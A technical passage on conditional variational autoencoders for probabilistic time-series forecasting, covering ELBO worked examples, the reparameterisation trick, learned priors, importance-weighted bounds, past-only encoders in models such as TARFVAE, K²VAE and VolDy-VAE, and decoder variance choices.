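Every quantity in the derivation can be computed exactly in a small example with no history, where $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, $y \mid z \sim \mathcal{N}(z, 1)$, and the observed value is $y = 2$. Adding the two variances gives $y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2)$, so the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(4\pi) - 1 = -2.266$. The true posterior is $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$, centred halfway between the prior mean and the observation because the prior and the likelihood have the same variance.

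| Encoder distribution $q$ | Reconstruction | KL to the prior | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$, the true posterior | −1.669 | 0.597 | −2.266 | 0 |
| $\mathcal{N}(1, 1)$, right centre, too wide | −1.919 | 0.500 | −2.419 | 0.153 |
| $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, the prior | −3.419 | 0 | −3.419 | 1.153 |
| $\mathcal{N}(2, 0.1)$, close to the observation | −0.969 | 2.701 | −3.670 | 1.405 |

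The ELBO equals the log-likelihood when the encoder returns the true posterior. An encoder that ignores $y$ and returns the prior has a KL term of zero but reconstructs badly. The encoder in the last row reconstructs best but has the lowest ELBO of the four, because it places $z$ where the prior density is low, which makes the KL term large.

The KL column needs no sampling. For a normal encoder with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, and a normal prior with means $a_j$ and standard deviations $b_j$, the components of $z$ being independent under both,

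$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{b_j}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2 + (\mu_j - a_j)^2}{2 b_j^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

For a standard normal prior, the KL divergence becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2)$, as Kingma and Welling derive. For $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$, the shift in mean from 0 to 1 contributes 0.5, and the drop in variance from 1 to 0.5 contributes 0.097.

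### The reparameterisation trick

The reconstruction term is harder to differentiate because it is an average over draws from $q$, and the encoder's weights determine where those draws fall. Ordinary random sampling gives the value of a draw but not its derivative with respect to the weights. One general remedy multiplies $\log p(y \mid z, x)$ for each draw by the gradient of $\log q$ at that draw. Training with these gradient estimates makes draws with high $\log p(y \mid z, x)$ more likely, but the estimates are very noisy.

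Kingma and Welling move the randomness outside the network. The encoder outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, a random number generator supplies $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and the latent variable is

$$z = \mu(x, y) + \sigma(x, y) \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The draw has the same distribution as before, but for a fixed $\varepsilon$ it is now a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, and standard backpropagation gives the gradient.

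The one-dimensional example shows how much reparameterisation helps. With the encoder at $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, the gradient of the reconstruction term with respect to $\mu$ is exactly 2. From a single draw, the reparameterised estimate is $2 - z$, which has mean 2 and variance 1. The alternative estimate, $z \log p(2 \mid z)$, also has mean 2, but its variance is 29, so it needs 29 times as many draws for the same precision. Subtracting the best constant from the score reduces the variance to 9.5. Rezende and colleagues show that when the score is a sum of weakly correlated terms, one for each latent variable, the variance of the alternative estimate grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, while that of the reparameterised gradient stays bounded.

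With the gradient of the KL term included, the expected gradients in the example are $2 - 2\mu$ for the mean and $1/\sigma - 2\sigma$ for the standard deviation. Both are zero at $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, so gradient ascent leads the encoder to the true posterior without computing it directly.

Kingma and Welling found that one draw of $z$ per data point was enough when each update averaged over a batch of about 100 points. The reparameterization trick needs a continuous $z$ that a smooth function can produce from noise with a fixed distribution. The normal, logistic and Student's t distributions, among others, meet this requirement. If $z$ takes only a few discrete values, the model can sum over them instead.

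### Training reconstructs, forecasting predicts

During training, the decoder receives values of $z$ from an encoder whose input includes the true future values $y$. When the model forecasts, $y$ is not yet known, so $z$ is drawn from the prior. Sohn and colleagues describe the training task as reconstruction of $y$, which is easier than prediction. The KL term is the only part of the objective that connects the two tasks, by penalizing the difference between the encoder's distribution over $z$ and the prior.

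The posterior has to match the prior on average over futures, but any single posterior should differ from it, since a known future carries information about $z$. Averaging the posteriors over futures drawn from the model for the same history gives exactly the prior. In the one-dimensional example, the posterior for an observation $y$ is $\mathcal{N}(y/2, 0.5)$. Since $y$ has variance 2, the posterior means have variance 0.5, and adding each posterior's own variance of 0.5 gives 1, the prior variance.

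An encoder that departs from this balance can make forecasts worse even as the reconstruction term improves. Suppose it returns $\mathcal{N}(y, 0.1)$ for every $y$, which makes $z$ an almost exact copy of the future. The best decoder for that encoder has mean $0.952z$ and variance 0.095, and the average reconstruction term improves from −1.42 to −0.24. However, forecasts made with $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ have a variance of 1.00, while the data have a variance of 2, so the intervals are about 29% too narrow. The KL term penalises this encoder enough to lower the average ELBO from −1.77 to −1.94.

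Sohn and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, putting extra weight on the KL term, did not help in their experiments. The second draws $z$ from the prior during training as well, which makes the encoder identical to the prior and removes the KL term. Training and forecasting then draw $z$ the same way, but $z$ carries no information about the future values the decoder has to predict, so the decoder does best by giving the same distribution for every $z$.

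Their experiment on handwritten digits supports this. The models were given one quarter of an image and predicted the rest, and were scored by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). An ordinary network without a latent variable scored 99.75, and the model that drew $z$ from the prior in training scored 99.82. The conditional VAE, estimated the same way, scored 68.39. The order can change when the task needs a single best answer. In the bird segmentation experiment in the *Supplementary Material* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015), the model trained on prior draws overlapped slightly better with the correct outlines on validation images, at 83.6% against 82.9% for the conditional VAE. The likelihood matters more to a forecaster who wants a distribution of futures. Some forecasting models nevertheless use encoders that do not take $y$ as input.

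### A fixed prior or a learned one

If the prior has its own weights, training can also correct the forecast for the copying encoder $\mathcal{N}(y, 0.1)$ by changing the prior. The encoder's values of $z$, pooled over all futures, follow $\mathcal{N}(0, 2.1)$, and training can move the prior to that distribution. The forecast variance then returns to exactly 2, and the average ELBO rises to −1.77, which equals the average log-likelihood. In general, the normal prior with the lowest average KL for a given history has the same mean and variance as the encoder's pooled draws for that history. A learned prior is therefore a small forecaster that predicts $z$ from $x$.

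With a fixed prior, the encoder and decoder have to adjust through the rescaling described in the previous section. Here the encoder would divide its $z$ by $\sqrt{2.1}$, and the decoder would multiply it back. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that, for a standard class of conditional VAEs with normal encoders and priors, switching to a standard normal prior in this way can always preserve both the ELBO and the output distribution. This equivalence concerns what the models can represent and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds both solutions equally easily. A decoder of limited size may struggle to learn the rescaling in addition to the mapping from $z$ to the outputs.

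Forecasters use both designs. Koochali and colleagues, for example, keep a standard normal prior and give the encoder both the history and the target. With either design, a normal prior cannot match pooled draws that fall into two separate clusters, as they might for the factory. Some forecasts would then use values of $z$ on which the decoder has had little or no training.

*Synthesizing Photorealistic Images with Deep Generative Learning* (2022) raises a different objection to the fixed prior. When a model fills in missing parts of images, the training data contain only one completion for each partial image. A flexible decoder can learn to output that completion and ignore $z$. The bound then becomes an equality, and nothing in the objective discourages this solution. Forecasting has the same structure, since each history has one observed future. But the equivalence result implies that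 a learned prior also allows this solution. The similarity of training windows works against it, because a network that cannot memorise each history has to give similar histories similar forecasts, and their futures differ.

### Estimating the likelihood itself

The ELBO understates the log-likelihood by an unknown gap, which makes it a poor basis for comparing two trained models. Importance sampling gives a better estimate. It draws $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ from the encoder and corrects each draw for having come from $q$ instead of the prior:

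$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{p(y \mid z^{(k)}, x)\; p(z^{(k)} \mid x)}{q(z^{(k)} \mid x, y)}.$$

If $q$ is the true posterior, every weight equals $p(y \mid x)$ by Bayes' rule, so one draw gives the exact answer. Otherwise the weights vary, but their average is still an unbiased estimate of $p(y \mid x)$.

Rezende and colleagues used this estimator, and Sohn and colleagues compared it with plain averaging over prior draws. With three quarters of the digit to predict, 100 draws from the encoder gave a negative log-likelihood of 63.91, while 10,000 draws from the prior gave 68.39 because they missed much of the probability. With only one quarter to predict, the two methods gave nearly equal values, 20.95 and 20.96. Averaging over prior draws takes far more draws when the output is large and uncertain, as it is over a long forecast horizon.

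The logarithm of the estimate still tends to fall below $\log p(y \mid x)$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Burda and colleagues turned this into a family of bounds,

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the ordinary ELBO. They proved that the bound never gets looser as $K$ grows and that it approaches the log-likelihood if the weights are bounded. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains that the bound tightens because averaging more weights concentrates the estimate around the true value, and an average of many weights is less often close to zero than a single weight. In the one-dimensional example, with the prior as the encoder, the gap shrinks from 1.153 with one draw to about 0.07 with 10 and 0.006 with 100.

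The same bounds can serve as training objectives. The ordinary ELBO heavily penalises an encoder for any draw that fails to explain the data. Burda and colleagues argue that an encoder with only a fifth of its draws in the right region may still be good enough, and the weighted average penalises such an encoder less. They report richer latent representations and better test likelihoods on image data. The computation per update grows roughly in proportion to $K$. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes another drawback. With more draws, the encoder's gradient becomes weaker relative to its noise, so a tighter bound can make the encoder worse.

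The importance-weighted estimate scores the whole path jointly, unlike a CRPS averaged over steps. The encoder needs the actual future to produce its draws, so the score can be computed only once the outcome is known. A badly chosen decoder variance will also give a poor likelihood, even if the mean paths are good.

### TARFVAE as a full example

TARFVAE, the forecaster by Wei and colleagues, combines a learned prior, an encoder that takes past and future values as input, and a decoder that produces all $H$ steps in one pass. It handles several parallel series, or channels, each with its own group of latent numbers. Unusually, it places a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations, between the encoder and the decoder.

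The flow addresses the gap in the bound. A normal $q$ cannot match a posterior that is skewed or curved, however good the encoder network is. Wei and colleagues therefore draw an initial $z_0$ from a normal distribution and bend it. Each block of the flow leaves the first channel alone and rescales and shifts every later channel $j$ by amounts that depend on the channels before it:

$$z'_1 = z_1, \qquad z'_j = \big(z_j - t_j(z_{<j}, x, y)\big) \odot \exp\big(s_j(z_{<j}, x, y)\big).$$

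A Transformer, a network that weighs how relevant the elements of a sequence are to one another, computes $s_j$ and $t_j$. The order of the channels reverses between blocks, so the channel that one block leaves unchanged changes in the next. For example, if two channels have one latent number each, with $s_2 = z_1$ and $t_2 = 0$, the spread of the second channel is 0.37 when $z_1 = -1$ and 2.7 when $z_1 = 1$. In a joint normal distribution, that spread would not depend on $z_1$. With a single channel, these equations change nothing, so the posterior stays normal.

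The bound requires the density of the transformed $z$. Stretching a region by a factor of $\exp(s)$ lowers the density there by the same factor, so

$$\log q(z \mid x, y) = \log q(z_0 \mid x, y) - \sum_{k,d} s_{k,d},$$

where the sum runs over the blocks $k$ and the latent components $d$. There is no longer a closed form for the KL term, and a single draw estimates it instead. Write $a$ and $b$ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for those of the encoder, $\varepsilon = (z_0 - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$ for the noise and $\hat{y}$ for the decoder's output. With the decoder's variance set to 1, the loss for one window is, up to a constant,

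$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \sum_d \left[\frac{(z_d - a_d)^2}{2b_d^2} + \log b_d\right] - \sum_d \left[\frac{\varepsilon_d^2}{2} + \log \sigma_{0,d}\right] - \sum_{k,d} s_{k,d}.$$

This is the negative ELBO, with the squared error as its reconstruction term. The sum that contains $a$ and $b$ trains the prior to predict the encoder's $z$ from the history. The terms in $\log \sigma_0$ and $s$ keep the encoder's posterior spread out, so that it doesn't shrink to a point.

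One training step goes as follows:

1. Normalise $x$ and $y$ with the mean and variance of $x$ alone, since those of $y$ will be unknown when forecasting.
2. Compute $a$ and $b$ from $x$ with the prior network.
3. Compute $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ from $x$ and $y$ with the encoder, and set $z_0 = \mu_0 + \sigma_0 \odot \varepsilon$.
4. Pass $z_0$ through the flow, together with $x$ and $y$, to get $z$.
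5. Decode $z$ and $x$ into $\hat{y}$. The decoder uses $z$ to look up relevant parts of the history by attention, and simple feed-forward layers do the rest.
6. Compute the loss and update the weights of all the networks.

Forecasting uses only the prior and the decoder and follows the sampling steps of the previous section. TARFVAE normalises $x$ and computes $a$ and $b$ once. For each path, it then draws a new $z = a + b \odot \varepsilon$, takes the decoder's mean as the path and undoes the normalisation.

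TARFVAE does not use the flow when forecasting, so the flow adds no computation at that stage. A flow that generates samples has to run in the inverse direction, one channel at a time, whereas TARFVAE runs its flow only forwards, during training. The drawback is that the distribution of $z$ at forecasting time is still normal, so any non-normal shape in the predictive distribution has to come from the decoder.

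Wei and colleagues select the version of the trained model whose median over 50 generated paths has the lowest squared error on validation data. The paths are sampled from the prior, so this selects for forecasting rather than reconstruction. Removing the flow raised the mean absolute error, averaged over eight datasets and four horizons, from 0.333 to 0.343, and removing the latent variable as well raised it to 0.349. These errors measure only point forecasts, so they do not show whether the more flexible posterior improves the predictive distribution. The encoder, decoder and prior in these tests all use the same plain feed-forward blocks, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation because the three networks serve different purposes.

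## Encoders that see the future and encoders that see only the past

TARFVAE's encoder takes the true future $y$ as input, as in the conditional VAE of Sohn's group. Several recent forecasters that their developers call VAEs have encoders that compute a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ from the history alone. The history is also available when forecasting, so these models draw $z$ from the encoder, and the KL term has no gap between training and forecasting to close. However, $y$ enters training only through the loss, so $z$ cannot encode which of the possible futures occurred.

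### Three past-only designs

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *$K^2$ VAE*, cut the history into patches, which are short blocks of consecutive values, and extrapolate them in a latent space with a learned linear system. For each future patch, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector. Apart from a term for reconstructing the history, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

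The derivation of the ELBO holds for any $q$, including one that ignores $y$, so this is a valid bound. But the likelihood it bounds is not that of the forecast. The prior is the same for every history and the decoder receives only $z$, so draws from the prior would give the same forecast whatever the history. The forecasts that Wu and colleagues evaluate come from the encoder:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid z)\, q(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

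The negative loss is also a lower bound on $\log \tilde p(y \mid x)$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This bound can be extremely loose, as the factory example will show.

*Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VolDy-VAE, whose encoder maps the past patches to a normal distribution over latent vectors. A single projection maps a sample of all these vectors to latent vectors for the whole horizon. The loss sums the negative log-likelihoods of the history and the future and a KL term weighted by $\beta$. *DecoVAE* (Marusov, Anikin and Zaytsev, 2026) splits the history into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder and encodes each separately, using Fourier coefficients for the remainder. It extrapolates a sample from each encoder over the horizon and adds the two results.

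| Model | Encoder input | Source of $z$ when forecasting | Decoder output at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARFVAE | History and future | Learned prior $p(z \mid x)$ | Mean, with variance fixed at 1 |
| K²VAE | History | Encoder $q(z \mid x)$ | Mean and standard deviation |
| VolDy-VAE | History | Encoder $q(z \mid x)$ | Mean and standard deviation |
| DecoVAE | History | Encoders for trend and season | One value |

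### Why the fit term prefers a single value of z

The following argument is a derivation from the loss, not an experimental result. Take one history $x$, fix the decoder, and let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the real distribution of futures after that history. Since $q$ does not depend on $y$, the two averages in the fit term can change places:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*(y \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z, x)\big] = \int q(z \mid x)\, g(z)\, dz, \qquad g(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*(y \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z, x)\big].$$

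Here $g(z)$ is the average score of the decoder's output at $z$ over all the futures that might follow. The fit term is a weighted average of $g$, so it is linear in $q$ and cannot exceed the largest value of $g$. It reaches that value when $q$ puts all its weight on the $z$ where $g$ is largest.

Only the KL term keeps $z$ random. With weight $\beta$ and a fixed prior $p(z)$, the best encoder distribution is

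$$q(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, \exp\big(g(z)/\beta\big),$$

which shrinks to a point as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the prior is learned, even this protection disappears, because the prior can shrink along with the encoder at no cost.

The fit term of a conditional VAE is also linear in $q(z \mid x, y)$, so for each future it is best when $q$ puts all its mass on a single $z$. The best $z$ differs from one future to another, so pooling over futures gives a spread of values, which the prior learns to sample from.

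The decoder has its own reason to ignore a past-only $z$. Once the history is known, $z$ and $y$ are independent, so the expected squared error at step $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(y_h - \mu_h(z)\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(y_h \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big(\mu_h(z) - \mathbb{E}[y_h \mid x]\big)^2.$$

The error grows when the decoder's mean varies with $z$. A flexible decoder that also receives $x$ therefore does best when its output is the same for every $z$, and all the learned uncertainty ends up in the decoder noise. If that noise is independent from step to step, the forecast values are too.

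### The factory with a past-only encoder

When $z$ is standard normal, a decoder with mean $(1, 1)$ for positive $z$ and $(-1, -1)$ for negative $z$, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, exactly reproduces both regimes in the factory example. Its forecasts have an average log-likelihood of 1.07.

With the same decoder, the past-only fit term is $-198$. Whatever $z$ the encoder draws, the future belongs to the other regime half the time, and the decoder then misses by 2, or twenty standard deviations, on each day. Since $g(z)$ is $-198$ for every $z$, moving the encoder's weight from positive to negative values does not change the fit term.

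The decoder can avoid the penalty by ignoring $z$ and giving each day an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.01. The fit term then rises to $-2.85$. Training on this objective therefore favors a forecast with no regimes and no link between the days over the correct one. A conditional VAE does not have this problem because its encoder sees the future values and can choose $z$ to match their sign.

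### How much randomness the KL term leaves

In K²VAE the decoder does not receive $x$, so $z$ has to encode the history as well, and the KL term penalizes all of that information. The three-step autoregressive series shows the effect with a one-dimensional $z$, a linear encoder and decoder, and a free decoder variance at each step. The optimum of the objective averaged over the whole series has a closed form, except for one equation that must be solved numerically. The table gives the resulting forecast when the last observed value is 10.

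| KL weight $\beta$ | Mean at step 1 | Variance at step 1 | Covariance of steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.51 | 0.34 |
| 1.32 or more | 0 | 2.78 | 0 |
| Correct forecast | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Noise in $z$ blurs the last observed value, which shifts the forecast at all three steps together. The sampled paths therefore have some dependence between steps, although the simplest form of the argument implies none. This dependence comes from uncertainty about the history, not from future noise, and no part of the loss matches it to the data. In this example the covariance cannot exceed 0.36 at any $\beta$, and it reaches that value only when the forecast has moved halfway to the long-run mean. At $\beta = 1.32$ the encoder transmits nothing and the model issues the climatological forecast.

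The published models are much larger. A long horizon and many channels add terms to the reconstruction loss, while the KL penalty for encoding a given fact about the history stays the same. K²VAE therefore probably operates near the top of the table, with little noise in $z$. VolDy-VAE is harder to place. It normalises each window, which lets the level of the series bypass $z$, but its loss averages the log-likelihood over steps and channels, which gives the KL term more relative weight unless $\beta$ is small.

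K²VAE's equations restrict the dependence further, because they define a covariance matrix for each future patch but none between patches. If the decoder also handles one patch at a time, like the network it inverts, then values in different patches are independent given the history, regardless of training. A 720-step forecast with 24-step patches would then consist of 30 independent pieces. VolDy-VAE uses the same random numbers for every future patch, so its architecture can represent dependence across the horizon, but its loss does not train it to learn the right amount.

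### Assumptions of the argument

The decoder could make up for dependence between forecast steps that $z$ fails to learn. It can learn this dependence itself if it feeds each sampled value into the next step or outputs a full covariance matrix. The losses of K²VAE and VolDy-VAE, however, treat the steps as independent given $z$.

It also describes the best solution with unlimited data. In practice each history occurs once, and an encoder with enough capacity could memorise the future that followed. Noise in $z$ makes this harder, because the decoder must give sensible forecasts for a neighbourhood of values. Wang and colleagues justify the noise similarly, saying that it regularises the latent representation and makes it robust to small input changes. The noise can therefore improve forecasts without representing the range of possible futures.

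### Why scores at single steps miss the loss

For the autoregressive series, the ideal past-only model whose decoder receives $x$ forecasts the three steps as independent normal distributions with the correct means and variances. Its expected CRPS is 0.564, 0.723 and 0.808 at the three steps, the same as for the true joint distribution. However, its average log-likelihood for the whole path is $-4.86$, compared with $-4.26$ for the true joint distribution, and its bound on the three-day total also differs.

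The factory is a partial exception because its marginals are wrong as well. The wide normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.60 per day, against 0.53 for the correct one. A forecast with the right two-peaked marginals but no link between the days would also have an expected CRPS of 0.53.

Wu and colleagues report CRPS and a normalised absolute error, both computed step by step. Wang and colleagues add the coverage and width of 95% intervals, a measure of calibration across quantiles, and the correlation between the predicted standard deviations of neighbouring steps. That correlation measures whether the intervals widen and narrow smoothly, but the forecast values at neighbouring steps could still be independent. The noise in their synthetic test is independent from step to step, so a model with independent errors is correct for that test.

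### The nearest experimental test

Nobody appears to have tested the argument on time series by training the same forecaster once with each kind of encoder. Wu and colleagues removed the Kalman-filter component that supplies the covariance of $z$, and the CRPS on 720-step transformer readings rose from 0.294 to 0.398. But that component also corrects the mean, so the result doesn't show how much the randomness alone helps. In their ablation of the loss, Wang and colleagues dropped the prediction term, the reconstruction term or the learned variance, but always kept the KL term.

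The closest evidence comes from images. Sohn and colleagues trained a network on prior draws, the Gaussian stochastic neural network, whose whole objective is the past-only fit term. They compared it with the same network with the noise set to zero. When half of a handwritten digit was hidden, the negative log-likelihood was 62.41 for the stochastic network, 62.18 for an ordinary network and 45.34 for the conditional VAE. With only a quarter hidden, the three scores were much closer, at 26.29, 25.99 and 20.96, as expected when the visible part leaves fewer plausible ways to complete the digit.

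They also combined the two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CVAE}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior samples}}.$$

The conditional VAE part trains $z$ to distinguish between outputs, and the other part trains the decoder on the draws it will receive at prediction time. The next table gives results for outlining birds in photographs and labelling regions of faces. The training times are for one forward and one backward pass on the face data, and come from Sohn and colleagues' supplement.

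| Training method | Negative log-likelihood, birds | Negative log-likelihood, faces | Overlap with correct bird outline | Training time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic twin | 3,450 | 5,170 | 85.1% | 20.8 ms |
| Prior samples | 3,462 | 4,829 | 85.4% | 21.7 ms |
| Conditional VAE | 801 | 1,268 | 84.5% | 32.8 ms |
| Hybrid | 1,021 | 1,867 | 85.1% | 38.0 ms |

Training on prior samples did not improve the likelihood on the birds, and on the faces it closed only a small part of the gap to the conditional VAE, but it gave the best outlines. Sohn and colleagues report that the stochastic network and the hybrid were both significantly more accurate than the deterministic twin on validation data. This is what we would expect if noise drawn without access to the output acts mainly as a regulariser. The hybrid recovered most of the conditional VAE's likelihood and matched the twin's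 accuracy on the test birds, but needed the most computation to train. All the latent-variable models take the same time to predict, since none of them uses the encoder during prediction.

The evidence is a limited guide to forecasting. Sohn and colleagues used a learned prior with no KL penalty, whereas K²VAE and VolDy-VAE use a fixed prior, which preserves some noise.

### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to let the encoder take $y$ as input. K²VAE's network for $q(z \mid x)$ could serve unchanged as a learned prior, and a second network, used only in training, would supply $q(z \mid x, y)$. The KL term would compare these two distributions instead of pulling the history's representation towards a standard normal. Forecasting would require the same computation as it does now, but the model would take on the conditional VAE's problems, including the difference between reconstruction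 and prediction.

Another option keeps the past-only encoder and averages the likelihood over several draws before taking the logarithm:

$$\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(y \mid z^{(k)}, x\big), \qquad z^{(k)} \sim q(z \mid x).$$

This quantity is no longer linear in $q$. A draw that fits the observed future can make up for others that do not, so different values of $z$ can specialise in different futures. With one draw, the correct factory decoder still gets $-198$. With seven draws it gets $-2.1$, which is better than the wide normal's $-2.85$, and with ten it gets 0.6. The factory is an easy case because half of all draws land in the right regime. Over a long horizon with many possible futures, hardly any draw comes close to the future that occurred. This difficulty led to encoders with access to $y$.

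The last remedy is to score a set of sampled paths together. The energy score is the average distance from the sampled paths to the real one, minus half the average distance between two sampled paths. The second term is quadratic in $q$ and rewards draws that differ, so putting all of $q$ on a single $z$ is no longer optimal. The distances have to be between whole paths. For the factory, the correct forecast has an expected energy score of 0.75, which is better than the 0.88 of the forecast with correct marginals but no link between the days. Training on the CRPS at each step would treat these two forecasts as equally good.

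## The decoder's error model: fixed variance, learned variance and scoring losses

The decoder's distribution $p(y \mid z, x)$ determines how heavily training penalises prediction errors and how much random variation forecasts have around each decoded path. Most forecasting VAEs use a normal distribution with independent errors. The simplest version gives every step the same variance $s^2$.

### Squared error as a constant variance

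With a constant variance, the log density of one observed future is

$$\log p(y \mid z, x) = -\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\|y - \mu(z, x)\|^2 - \frac{H}{2}\log(2\pi s^2).$$

If $s^2$ is fixed, the last term cannot change during training. Multiplying the negative ELBO by $2s^2$ then leaves a loss with two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\|y - \mu(z, x)\|^2 + 2s^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The fit term is now plain squared error, and the variance has become the weight on the KL term. Training on squared error plus a weighted KL term therefore implicitly sets a noise level. Code often averages the squared error over the $H$ steps and $C$ channels instead of summing it, which multiplies the implied variance by $HC$ for the same weight. A loss of mean squared error plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence corresponds to $s^2 = \beta H C / 2$. With $\beta = 1$, one series and 96 steps, the implied variance is 48, although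 the data are usually normalised to a variance of about 1. The KL term then dominates, and using $z$ does little to lower the loss.

### Why the forecasts come out too narrow

Koochali and colleagues observe that forecasters trained on squared error tend to produce very sharp, poorly calibrated distributions around the mean. Koochali (2024), in *Decision-Making in the Face of Uncertainty*, attributes this to squared error pulling forecasts towards the mean future, and notes that absolute error similarly pulls them towards the median. A VAE avoids this to the extent that $z$ identifies the future. Only the decoder noise can represent variation that $z$ does not capture, but forecasters such as TARFVAE omit that noise when they generate paths.

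The three-step autoregressive series shows the size of the effect. For a linear decoder that receives the history, the best VAE with a fixed $s^2$ has the same closed form as probabilistic principal component analysis. This VAE uses $z$ only for movements larger than the assumed noise. The table gives the share of outcomes that fall inside the central 95% intervals at each step.

| Assumed variance $s^2$ | Paths from decoder means | Paths with decoder noise |
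|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94%, 94%, 94% | 95%, 95%, 95% |
| 1 | 75%, 87%, 87% | 98%, 97%, 96% |
| 4 | 0%, 0%, 0% | over 99% at each step |

At $s^2 = 4$ the model does not use $z$, so all the decoder means coincide and the intervals have no width. Adding the noise back widens the intervals, but by too much whenever $s^2$ is too large.

No constant variance is right for a series whose volatility changes. If a series spends half its time in a calm state with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and half in a volatile state with standard deviation 1, the best constant variance is the average, 0.505, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.39. This interval contains practically every outcome in the calm state but only 84% in the volatile state. The latent variable can widen the forecast for some histories and not others, but the total variance never drops below $s^2$. If the encoder takes only the past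 as input and the decoder does not use $z$, the interval has the same width at every step and for every history.

### Learning the variance

The usual remedy is to let the decoder output a standard deviation $\sigma_h$ as well as a mean $\mu_h$ at each step. The loss at one step is then the full Gaussian negative log-likelihood, up to a constant:

$$\log \sigma_h + \frac{(y_h - \mu_h)^2}{2\sigma_h^2}.$$

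Where errors are large, a larger $\sigma_h$ reduces the second term, while the first term stops $\sigma_h$ from growing without limit. For a single error $r$, the loss is lowest at $\sigma_h = |r|$, where it equals $\log|r| + \tfrac12$. Making the error ten times as large multiplies the squared error by 100 but adds only about 2.3 to this loss.

The gradient with respect to the mean is $-(y_h - \mu_h)/\sigma_h^2$, which weights each error by $1/\sigma_h^2$. Statisticians have long used this weighting to estimate a mean from measurements of unequal quality. In the calm-and-volatile series, if the two noise levels are known, the unweighted average has 25 times the variance of the weighted average. The volatile observations carry little information about the mean, but squared error gives them the same weight as the calm ones.

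The weighting can also hinder training. If the mean is badly wrong in some region early in training, the network can raise $\sigma_h$ there, which shrinks the gradient that would have corrected the mean. Where the fit is nearly perfect, the loss falls without limit as $\sigma_h$ goes to zero, so implementations put a small lower bound on $\sigma_h$.

### VolDy-VAE

Wang, Zhuang and Wei (2026), in *Embracing Heteroscedasticity for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, put this loss into a past-only VAE. Heteroscedasticity means variance that changes over time. Their first version used one feed-forward network and split its output into a mean and a standard deviation. A later version, VolDy-VAE, separates the two paths. A feed-forward location head turns the latent vector of each 24-step patch into 24 means. The scale head is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that updates a hidden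 state as it moves along a sequence:

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(h_{t-1}, Z_t), \qquad \sigma_t = \mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{Linear}(h_t)) + \xi.$$

Here $t$ counts patches, $Z_t$ is the latent vector of patch $t$, the softplus function keeps the output positive, and $\xi$ is the small floor. The GRU first runs over the history patches, and its final state becomes the starting state for the future patches, so high volatility at the end of the history can carry over into the forecast. With a 96-step history and a 96-step horizon, the GRU makes four updates over the history and four over the horizon.

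The design follows GARCH, a classical model of financial volatility, in which

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is the previous error. With $\omega = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the long-run variance is 1. An error of 3 from that level raises the next variance to 1.8, and the expected excess then decays by a tenth at each step. Wang and colleagues describe the GRU as a learned, nonlinear version of this recursion, with persistence that depends on the input.

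The analogy with GARCH does not fully hold within the forecast horizon. When a GARCH model simulates a path, a large sampled shock on day 1 raises the variance on day 2 in that path. VolDy-VAE's scale head depends on the latent vectors and not on the sampled errors, so a shock drawn at one step has no effect on the noise at the next. Paths can differ in volatility only through the draw of $z$, and the loss of a past-only model does little to make $z$ vary between draws.

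### Testing the learned scale

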